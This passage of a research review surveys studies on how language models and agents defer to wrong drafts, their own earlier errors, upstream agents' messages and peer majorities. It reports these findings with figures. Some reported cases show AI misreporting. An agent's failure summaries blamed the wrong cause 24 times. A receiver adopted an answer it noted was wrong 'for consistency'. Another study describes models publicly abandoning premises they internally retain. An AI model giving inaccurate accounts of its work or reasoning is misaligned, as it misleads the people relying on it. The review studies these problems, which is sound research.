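A running sum is far simpler than most work people give agents, so Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent that repeats a mistake may also lack the ability to do better.

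*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test on ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when it made no invalid actions and 8.2% when it made at least one. But harder tasks cause more invalid actions and more failures, so this gap could exist even if past errors had no effect.

The researchers then paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The simulated house and the number of actions the agent had left stayed the same. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

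| Turns inserted | Drop in success after failed actions | Drop after neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3–4.7 points | 0.9–2.3 points | 2.0–3.8 points |
| 2 | 5.7–6.0 points | 3.0–3.8 points | 1.9–3.0 points |
| 3 | 8.2–8.8 points | 5.6–5.9 points | 2.6–2.9 points |

Past failures made success less likely, but the effect was far smaller than the 32-point gap in ordinary runs, and it didn't grow as the researchers added more failures. The growing drop in the first column came from the extra text. If self-conditioning compounded in this task, three failures should have lowered the chance of success more than one did, although three may be too few to show it.

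Wang and colleagues also trained models to make fewer invalid actions. Qwen3-8B then succeeded on 41.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 31.2% after training that rewarded only the final result. Having fewer errors in the context may have helped, but a model that makes fewer mistakes would do better anyway.

Some skills stay reliable over long tasks. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without thinking. For each one, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and notice whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in addition stayed roughly constant. Only recognition of repeated records clearly got worse, partly because the model had to remember records from much further back.

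Serval then secretly added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each new message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. Each time, it correctly added one to the wrong number it had inherited, much as doctors can accurately copy a false diagnosis.

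An agent's mistakes can also persist outside its context, for example in code it has changed, where deleting the conversation would not fix them. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

Correcting an error in an agent's history can make further errors more likely if the error remains in the agent's work. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over the tasks and got 50% of the next few entries right when they saw the original history. When the researchers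 rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the models got 44% right.

A truthful note about the mistake worked much better. It included the correct value and a warning that the plan was still wrong. The models then got 66% of the entries right, compared with 51% after a note of the same length with no useful content. The rewritten history also contained the correct value, but it gave the models no reason to think anything still needed fixing.

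## Can a model set aside an earlier answer once it is told to check it?

Deleting an earlier answer protects a model from any mistakes in the answer but also removes anything useful in it. A less drastic option is to leave the answer in the context and tell the model to check it before using it. Many reasoning models still do worse after checking the answer than if they had never seen it, although the strongest ones do only slightly worse.

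### Wrong drafts and an instruction to check them

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Four came from mathematics contests, and the others covered science, general knowledge, computer code and an arithmetic puzzle. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, then again after reading one or two wrong solutions. The second prompt told the model to go through each given solution step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct one. Contextual drag is the fall in accuracy caused by reading the wrong solutions.

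The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each test, so a model sometimes read its own work and sometimes another model's. The researchers kept only problems that these three had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. That left 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math contest, and each model attempted each problem 16 times.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
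|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Nemotron-32B | 84% | 68% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |

GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two of the other contests, and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4. Some of the Gemini figures may be wrong, because the paper lists identical scores for Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in several places, including all three results for the 2025 AIME. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had an advantage, because the drafts came from weaker models and the problems were hard for those models.

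Every draft in this test was wrong, so the losses alone don't show excessive deference. When given a correct draft instead, GPT-OSS-20B solved 73% of the same AIME problems, up from 52% without a draft. If a share q of drafts is correct, its expected accuracy is 73q + 17.5(1 − q), which exceeds 52 only when q is above about 62%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore gains from a draft only if the draft's author is more reliable on these problems than it is.

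A model that revises its own work doesn't have such an author. If GPT-OSS-20B starts with drafts that are right 52% of the time, the same formula predicts about 46% accuracy after one revision. This is a rough estimate, because wrong drafts are more common on harder problems. But it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved.

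The instruction to check the draft caused much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy. When the researchers left the wrong draft in place but removed the instruction, the model solved 41% of the AIME problems instead of 18%. They suggest that checking can reduce accuracy by making replies longer. On the general-knowledge questions, however, the instruction raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24% to 41%. Telling a model to check is therefore not a safe default, and developers would have to test it on their particular model and task.

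### What remains after the draft is rejected

A model might repeat a draft's mistakes only because it didn't notice them. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the model several times, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied.

Labeling the draft as wrong did not restore accuracy on the contest problems. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 18% on the 2024 AIME problems, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 44% to 25%. Nemotron-32B recovered to 77%, still 7 points below its score without a draft. On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models tested did better with a labeled wrong draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so the label ruled out one option. It also ruled out an option on the multiple-choice science questions, but all six models still did worse there than with no draft.

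In runs where the model had itself correctly declared the draft incorrect, Nemotron-32B solved 93% of the AIME problems, more than without a draft. Qwen3-32B solved 49%, against 65% without a draft, and GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28%, against 52%. Models probably spot errors more often on problems they understand well, which would raise their scores in these runs. That may partly explain Nemotron-32B's recovery, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly despite this advantage.

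Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, shows what the models took from the drafts. A player must combine four whole numbers, using each once, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the draft answer is (6 + 2) × 3 + 1, which makes 25. Correct solutions include (6 + 2) × 3 × 1 and 6 × (2 + 3 − 1).

Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation. The first solution is at distance 1 from the draft because only the last operation differs. The second has a different structure and is further away.

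The models wrote solutions closer to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. This was true even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong, and when the researchers removed a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. In most cases, it was also true when the model had rejected the draft.

Staying close to a draft can be reasonable, since a correct solution may be one change away. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the puzzle fell from 78% to 42% after a wrong draft, but its accuracy was 79% in the runs where it rejected the draft. Most of the loss must therefore have come from runs where it didn't. In the contests, rejecting the draft was not enough to recover the lost accuracy. A faulty proof may be harder to repair than a faulty sum, but the study did not test this.

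### The same wrong answer, repeated

*Pigeonholing* examined how models respond when nobody warns them that an earlier answer may be wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning and coding problems with a wrong answer already in the context. This answer, usually the model's own most common mistake, appeared either as the user's suggestion ("I think the correct answer is...") or as the model's earlier reply, after which the user repeated the question without comment.

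Accuracy fell by an average of 38% in spatial reasoning and 40% in coding. In spatial reasoning, the fall was similar whether the wrong answer came from the user (39%) or appeared as the model's own (37%). The coding test used only problems that each model had failed on its first try, so its result applies to work near the limit of a model's ability.

Repetition made the effect stronger. In three small open models, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10–42% after one wrong reply and by 24–62% after five identical ones. The models also increasingly gave the planted answer. When Gemma 2 9B chose a wrong option on a set of graduate-level science questions, it was the planted one 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

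This looks like double counting. A user who repeats a question is probably dissatisfied with the answer, which is if anything a reason to doubt it. Zeng and Zhang and Koo found little double counting in clinical data, but they repeated measurements and whole notes, while this experiment repeated a direct answer to the question.

When asked repeatedly about 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor staff, the three larger models rarely departed from their usual position. They reversed it in 18% of replies when the user took the opposite view, and in 28% when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply. The models had never given that earlier reply, so the influence came from its place in the conversation. The user had expressed no opinion in that case, so flattery can't explain the reversals.

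Even a correct example can make a model's answers less varied. The researchers asked for 50 solutions to each of five coding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote between 3 and 45 distinct solutions per problem on its own. After a correct solution had appeared as its reply five times, it wrote only one distinct solution for three of the problems. On open questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 49 distinct replies in 50 to 8, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Repetition is fine for a user who only wants a correct program, but a user who wants alternatives would do better to start a new conversation.

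### Why thinking helped with sums but not with drafts

These results seem to contradict the running-sum experiment, in which thinking removed self-conditioning. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both that experiment and the one on contextual drag used Qwen3 models with thinking turned on.

The two tasks use the earlier answer differently. In the running sum that Sinha and colleagues used, every turn posed a new question, and the model needed only the latest total, whether or not it was right. A thinking model could therefore take that one number from the history, do the new calculation and ignore the rest. In the drag experiment, the earlier answer was a draft solution to the same problem the model had to solve. The prompt required the model to check the draft's argument step by step until it found a fatal error, and giving the draft's answer counted as a mistake.

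This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it directly. A direct test would show the same model wrong answers, sometimes to the current problem and sometimes to a different one, with thinking on and off. The drag study included only reasoning models, so it shows that thinking doesn't remove drag but can't show whether thinking reduces it. In the pigeonholing study, wrong answers misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also thinks before answering, but the researchers limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens.

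Having to read the old answer closely can't be the whole cause, because removing the instruction to check made Qwen3-32B worse on general knowledge. Difficulty may also matter. The sums were easy for the models, while the drag study chose problems that strong open models often got wrong. A wrong suggestion probably influences a model more when the model is unsure of the answer, though neither study varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

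A third possibility is that a longer context makes a model think less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that when irrelevant material surrounded a problem, reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning and rated the same reasoning more confidently. Asking for more thorough thought lengthened the reasoning but didn't eliminate the difference in length. Those experiments didn't involve wrong drafts, so the link to contextual drag is conjecture.

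### The dispute over unaided self-correction

Researchers disagree about whether a model can improve its own answer without outside feedback, such as a test result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, says that such self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning. But in some experiments, models have improved their answers by critiquing and rewriting them.

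*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. As with re-derivation, the net effect of revision depends on how often the first answer is right. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Two results from the study show how much the starting accuracy matters.

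| | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35% | 35% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19% | 5% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but only the smaller model's score improved. Its first score was surprisingly low, and missing answers counted as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting.

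Zhang tested 29 open models on three tasks, which gave 82 combinations of model and task. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Losses were most common on the reading questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse, compared with 10 of 28 in arithmetic and 9 of 26 in causal reasoning. Eleven models answered the reading questions under five wordings of the request to revise, and average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with a neutral request. When the wording pushed models to change their answers, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

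Strong models may face another obstacle to correcting their errors besides high starting accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. A strong model makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder for it to find.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the test. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising changes the problem. If the software stops as soon as an answer is right, revision can't spoil right answers, so accuracy can't fall. A deployed agent can't stop this way because it doesn't have the correct answers.

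Another option is to predict when revision will help. Zhang trained simple classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 81% without revision, 72% if the model always revised, and 86% with the classifier. But for a Qwen3 coding model on causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, and the classifier prevented all of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some of the classifiers may not have been tested on fresh data.

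Thinking models can catch some of their own errors before they answer, but they recover from errors more often than ordinary models only on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often models reached the right answer after at least one detectable failure in their reasoning. On a set of visual puzzles, thinking models did so 23% of the time and ordinary models 8%. On a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often.

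Remembering a failed attempt can help an agent when it has real evidence of the failure. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent tried to fix real bugs in Python programs, and 181 of its attempts failed. A second attempt with no memory of the first succeeded in 29.8% of those cases. The success rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the agent had a lesson it had written about its failure, which cost less than one cent per retry. With labeled drafts, by contrast, telling a model that an answer was wrong often didn't help. A record of a failed repair may contain details about the bug, while the labels indicated only that the final answer was wrong.

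An agent's own account of its failure may leave out the real cause. In a *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) puzzle about unscrewing bolts, an agent running a model called Sol failed and restarted 24 times. In all 24 summaries it wrote for its next attempt, the agent blamed execution or observation, for example a missing screenshot. In 15 it told itself to continue or retest the failed plan, and it didn't propose a different plan in any of them. A model that relies on such a summary inherits both the bad plan and a wrong explanation of why it failed.

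### Cleaning the context

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of improving a draft before the model used it. In one, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the other, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, picked out the steps of the draft that fit the strategy, and solved the problem with only those steps.

Filtering was more reliable, probably because the strategy came from a clean start. On the science questions, filtering raised Nemotron-32B's score from 49% to 68%, slightly above what the model scored without a draft, while revising the draft left it at 48%. But filtering sometimes failed. Qwen3-32B scored 71% on general knowledge without a draft and 39% with a filtered one.

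Filtering takes three calls to the model, while ignoring the draft takes one. In these tests, where every draft was wrong, filtering was often little more accurate than starting without the draft. It would be worth the extra calls if it also kept most of the benefit of correct drafts.

### Training a model to start again

The same researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to discard bad drafts. They built 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. In these examples, the model approves correct drafts and reuses their answers, but rejects wrong drafts and then solves the problem as if it had never seen them.

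| Contest | Change in accuracy with a wrong draft | Change in accuracy with a correct draft |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +23 points | −22 points |
| AIME 2025 | +2 points | −25 points |
| HMMT 2024 | +6 points | −25 points |
| HMMT 2025 | +7 points | −28 points |

The trained model was misled less often, but it also made much less use of correct drafts. On the 2024 AIME problems, the training helps overall if at least half of the drafts are wrong. On the two sets from HMMT, another mathematics contest, about four in five would have to be wrong, and on the 2025 AIME more than nine in ten. The training mostly replaced too much deference with too little. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy by just 2 to 5 points when the draft was wrong.

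The pigeonholing researchers also used reinforcement learning, but planted wrong answers in the training prompts. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. When the context contained earlier wrong replies, these models scored on average 43% higher than models with the same training but no planted errors. When the wrong answer came from the user, they scored 60% higher. Some of the improvement carried over to tests on other subjects. The training did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts, which also requires being able to solve the problem.

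Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid whatever answer its context suggests. After three planted wrong replies, Gemma 2 2B answered 4% of the graduate-level science questions correctly before this training and 34% after it. With nothing planted, a Gemma model trained this way scored only 14%. Ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three would give a score of about 34%. The comparison is rough, because a score as low as 14% suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. But if the model has learned this shortcut, it will also reject correct suggestions.

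The proprietary models in the drag and pigeonholing studies date from 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already resisted wrong drafts far better than the open models, so the large losses may not apply to the flagship models of late 2026.

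## When does another agent's answer override a correct one?

A model checking a draft solution to a contest problem can rely only on its own ability to solve that problem. A downstream agent often has other evidence, such as a database or documents that contain the answer, so it should be able to catch an upstream agent's mistake. The controlled study by Gong and colleagues, which found an override rate of 11%, tested whether downstream agents do catch such mistakes.

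### The handoff experiment

In this study, one agent (the sender) answers a question and passes its reasoning and draft answer to a second agent (the receiver), which reviews the draft and gives the final answer. An automated search for good agent designs produced the same two-step arrangement for two of the benchmarks.

The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD involves writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages. In the main experiment, the sender was GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. The receiver was GPT-4o mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 or Qwen3.6-plus.

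The researchers independently varied whether the receiver had its own evidence, such as the database's structure or the relevant passages, and whether it saw the sender's message or "N/A" in its place. Message value is accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it, so a negative value means the message lowered accuracy. The table shows scores with GPT-4o mini as the receiver, some of which include partial credit.

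| Benchmark (sender's error rate) | Neither | Message only | Evidence only | Evidence and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (61%) | 5% | 31% | 39% | 40% |
| HotpotQA (50%) | 33% | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| MuSiQue (44%) | 15% | 53% | 46% | 54% |
| DROP (18%) | 14% | 86% | 64% | 87% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (13%) | 26% | 72% | 52% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, the message raised the receiver's score by 34.3 points when the receiver had no evidence and lowered it by 5.7 points when it did. As expected, the message helped less when the receiver had evidence, and this held for all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. More surprisingly, outside BIRD, giving GPT-4o mini the evidence as well as the message added less than two points over the message alone.

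### Weak senders and strong receivers

The 11% override rate with evidence available is an average over all receivers and benchmarks. The rate ranged from 1 in 67 (1.5%) for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 24 in 75 (32%) for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD. Each receiver's total overrides and rescues on the four benchmarks other than DROP show which receivers gained and which lost.

| Receiver | Right alone | Overridden | Wrong alone | Rescued |
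|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 361 | 43 (12%) | 269 | 74 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 (13%) | 242 | 72 (30%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 (17%) | 175 | 27 (15%) |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 (11%) | 147 | 12 (8%) |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 497 | 51 (10%) | 133 | 17 (13%) |

All five receivers lost correct answers at broadly similar rates. The two weaker receivers had more wrong answers to correct and improved overall, while the three stronger ones got worse. On DROP, where the sender was right 82% of the time, its messages helped four of the five receivers.

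In 13 of the 20 combinations behind this table, the receiver was significantly less accurate with the message than without it, and six of those differences remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. By Blackwell's result, free information shouldn't make an agent less accurate if the agent uses it correctly, so these receivers gave the messages too much weight. They weren't told how often the sender was right, but they could check. On HotpotQA, the sender was right half the time, while every receiver could answer at least about 80% of the questions from the passages alone.

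Better senders wrote more useful messages. When GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen-plus wrote the messages, average message value was never negative, and GPT-5.4's messages were worth 29 points on MuSiQue. Even wrong messages can help when the receiver can't solve a question alone. Kimi K2.6's 87 wrong answers on MuSiQue raised accuracy by 19 points on the 69 questions that the receiver couldn't solve alone and lowered it by 23 points on the 18 that it could. Where a wrong message helped, the right answer usually appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

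### Answer substitution

Gong and colleagues audited 82 overrides and found that in 77 of them (94%) the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. They call this answer substitution. If the messages had only confused the receivers, the errors would have been scattered.

To test whether receivers were following the conclusion, the researchers had another model rewrite each message to argue for the opposite one. This made right answers wrong and wrong answers right, but kept the format and most of the cited facts. The receiver had the same passages every time. On HotpotQA questions that the sender had got right, the receiver's accuracy was 91% with no message, 96% with the original message and 57% with the reversed one. On questions that the sender had got wrong, it was 57% with no message, 37% with the original and 67% with the reversed one. Accuracy moved with the conclusion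 in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark that the researchers tested.

The rewriting also changed the reasoning, so a stricter version altered only the final answer and at most one sentence of each correct message, making the message self-contradictory. On MuSiQue questions that the receivers could solve alone, GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer in 12 of 48 cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 in only 3 of 49. These switches are hard to defend as reasonable deference, because both the receiver's evidence and the sender's own reasoning supported the right answer. On BIRD, only one answer in 113 changed, perhaps because the receiver could rebuild the query from the intact reasoning.

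### Ruling out other explanations

Receivers might defer because the message seems to come from a colleague. To test this, the researchers relabeled the same wrong messages and counted overrides on HotpotQA questions that the receiver had answered correctly on its own.

| What the receiver saw | GPT-4o mini (64 questions) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (64) | Kimi K2.6 (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
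| Draft from a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Draft from an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Draft with no source | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Teammate's draft, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The label made no detectable difference, so deference to a teammate can't explain the overrides. The plain instruction to put the evidence first didn't help significantly.

A message affects the receiver's answer even when it arrives after the receiver has formed a view, so early anchoring can't be the cause. In a further test, the receiver answered from the evidence before seeing the message, and right messages still helped and wrong ones still did damage.

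Models also change some answers whenever they review a question. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini run the same review step on 400 HotpotQA questions, once with the message and once with a placeholder. When the sender was wrong, 34 answers were right with the placeholder but wrong with the message, and only 5 showed the reverse. An extra call alone would not produce such a lopsided result.

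Finally, overrides might happen because the receiver doesn't reason about its evidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce overrides on HotpotQA, and GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15% to 32%, though none of the changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, however, Kimi K2.6's overrides fell from 10 to 5 of the 11 questions that allowed a comparison.

In 60 overrides by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, the written reasoning nearly always cited the relevant evidence. In one case, DeepSeek had to say whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was the director from the US. It wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then chose Wang too "for consistency". Neglect of the evidence therefore can't explain every override, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. GPT-4o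 mini and GPT-5.4 usually wrote no real reasoning, despite being asked for it.

The study leaves open whether the message replaces the receiver's own conclusion or outweighs it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for signs of agents' original premise in the internal computations of four models. It compared the strength of this signal in agents that gave in to their peers with its strength in agents whose peers had agreed with them. The signal in the agents that gave in was 6% as strong in a Llama model, 35% in Gemma, 45% in Qwen3.6-27B and 135% in Qwen3.5-4B. So some models may keep a premise that they publicly abandon. The comparison is rough because it uses different questions for the two groups, and Llama's figure rose to 34% under another setting of the measure.

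### The price of removing messages

Gong and colleagues measured how much hiding wrong messages from the receiver would improve accuracy, using the correct answers to identify which messages were wrong. Removing these messages raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD but only 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the receiver could seldom solve the affected questions anyway. Removing right messages lowered accuracy by 20.7 and 25.4 points respectively.

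A deployed system would need a detector to flag suspicious messages, and it would sometimes remove right ones by mistake. The detector's precision is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removal breaks even when the gain from the wrong messages it removes equals the loss from the right ones:

break-even precision = loss / (loss + gain)

For BIRD, this is 20.7/(20.7 + 10.9), or 66%. The researchers then tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message together with the receiver's evidence. The study doesn't report the loss for MuSiQue directly, but it can be calculated from the averages.

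| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing a wrong message | 10.9 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Loss from removing a right message | 20.7 points | 18.9 points | 25.4 points |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Precision of the real detector | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Accuracy before and after removing flagged messages | 40.0% → 46.0% | 53.9% → 55.3% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

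Accuracy rose where the detector's precision was above the break-even level and fell where it wasn't, as the formula predicts. The changes are small for samples of this size.

The detector's precision is low on 2WikiMultihopQA largely because the sender is usually right, with only 13% of its messages wrong. On BIRD, the detector caught 61% of wrong messages and flagged about 9% of right ones. At those rates, its precision on 2WikiMultihopQA would be only about 52%. So as senders improve, a detector has to become much more accurate to be worth using. Re-derivation follows a similar rule, since checking a mostly reliable verdict can do more harm than good.

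Replacing the receiver helped more than removing the message. When the sender was wrong, giving the question to another model without the message added a further 11 to 24 points. On BIRD, most of the variation between replacement models came from how accurate each was on its own. A developer who can afford a strong detector should therefore consider having it answer the question instead.

Pointing out the sender's specific error and the evidence against it also helped. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and pointing to an error that didn't exist didn't help.

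### Predicting which answers are wrong

A system could let the receiver change its answer and then block the bad changes, instead of checking the message. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains that this is difficult because an override is a change from a correct answer, so recognizing one requires knowing that the first answer was correct. A model that reliably knew this would have had little reason to change its answer.

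Hu measured how well various signals distinguish a model's right first answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, the best signal identified the right answer 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A confidence filter that caught about 95% of overrides also blocked most rescues. The model's written explanation for changing its answer did no better than chance. These limits apply to signals from the model itself. Checking against outside evidence adds information, which Hu recommends supplying before the model revises its answer.

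A system can also estimate how likely the receiver is to be wrong from how likely the sender is to be wrong. An older approach assumes that a less reliable sender can never lower the receiver's risk. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped this assumption, because a receiver that notices and rejects a mistake may be safer than one that accepts a message without question. For a single sender, their formula is:

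log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − r)·δ₀ + r·δ₁

Here b reflects the receiver's own signs of uncertainty, and r is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong. A small neural network computes δ₀ and δ₁ from the exchange, where δ₀ is the effect on risk if the sender is right and δ₁ is the effect if the sender is wrong. Suppose b = −1, which alone gives a 27% risk, and the receiver has clearly copied the sender, so that δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 1.5. The receiver's risk falls to 15% with a reliable sender (r = 0.1) and rises to 50% with an unreliable one (r = 0.8). If the receiver had instead corrected the sender, δ₁ could be negative.

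Ganguly and colleagues tested this on teams of four small Qwen3 models. In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, their estimates separated right final answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on the receiver's text alone. AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was higher by about 0.05 on average. But with the smallest model, the estimates for medical questions were close to chance. The method needs the receiver's reply, so it can flag an answer for another look but can't prevent the override.

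### Several peers at once

Solomon Asch studied a related effect in people in the 1950s. His participants judged the length of lines after hearing a whole group give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about 32% of the time (described in Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026, *LLMs Trust Their Own*). Researchers now run similar tests on language models, usually with invented peers who state an answer without evidence.

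Models abandon correct answers more often when more peers give a wrong one. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), 23 open models answered questions alone and then again after reading peers' answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one wrong peer overrode 11% of right answers and four overrode 23%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the figures were 43% and 71%. As in the handoff study, models that abandoned a right answer mostly adopted the peers' wrong one. With four peers, they did so in 84% to 89% of cases.

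Giving weight to the number of peers who agree makes sense if they judge independently, and the prompts gave models little reason to think otherwise. Some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses, which a model should give up easily. But when Hussain and Nielbo kept only the correct answers that models had stuck to against one wrong peer, models still gave up 15% of them on MMLU when four peers disagreed.

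Qu and colleagues concluded that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. With six wrong peers, models changed correct answers to wrong ones 63% of the time, compared with 16% with a mixed group. With six correct peers, they changed wrong answers to correct ones 52% of the time, compared with 33%. But the mixed group already favored the correct answer, because half its members gave it while the others each gave a different wrong one. This left more room for wrong peers to increase the rate. The final rates of 63% and 52% are much closer than the increases of 47 and 19 points, and the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

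Peers are most persuasive when their answer already seems plausible to the model. In Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), *Herd Behavior*, models changed their answer 48% of the time when a single peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% when the peer gave the option the model thought least likely. The paper reports that confident peers are more persuasive, but it defines a peer's confidence as the probability that the model itself assigned to the peer's answer. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who expressed certainty in words were less persuasive. Four peers who stressed how sure they were overrode 19% of right answers on MMLU, compared with 23% when peers stated their answer plainly and 25% when they added a brief reason.

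Plausibility also matters for recent flagship models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in a missing word in a sentence. When ten invented participants preferred a word that the model sometimes chose anyway, it chose that word 49 percentage points more often. The shift was 30 points for a word of similar meaning that it had never used, and zero for one with a very different meaning. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect. Several words could fit each blank, so these shifts were not necessarily mistakes, but they show that the newest models still respond to peers when they have no strong preference.

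Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions to resist peers. Those that clearly helped models keep right answers when peers were wrong also made them less likely to accept corrections when peers were right. The strongest, which asked models to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 8 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected by 15. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, and only in subjects such as mathematics where a model could work out the answer. In those subjects, models kept 78% of their right answers, up from 71%, and corrected 73% of their wrong ones, up from 63%.

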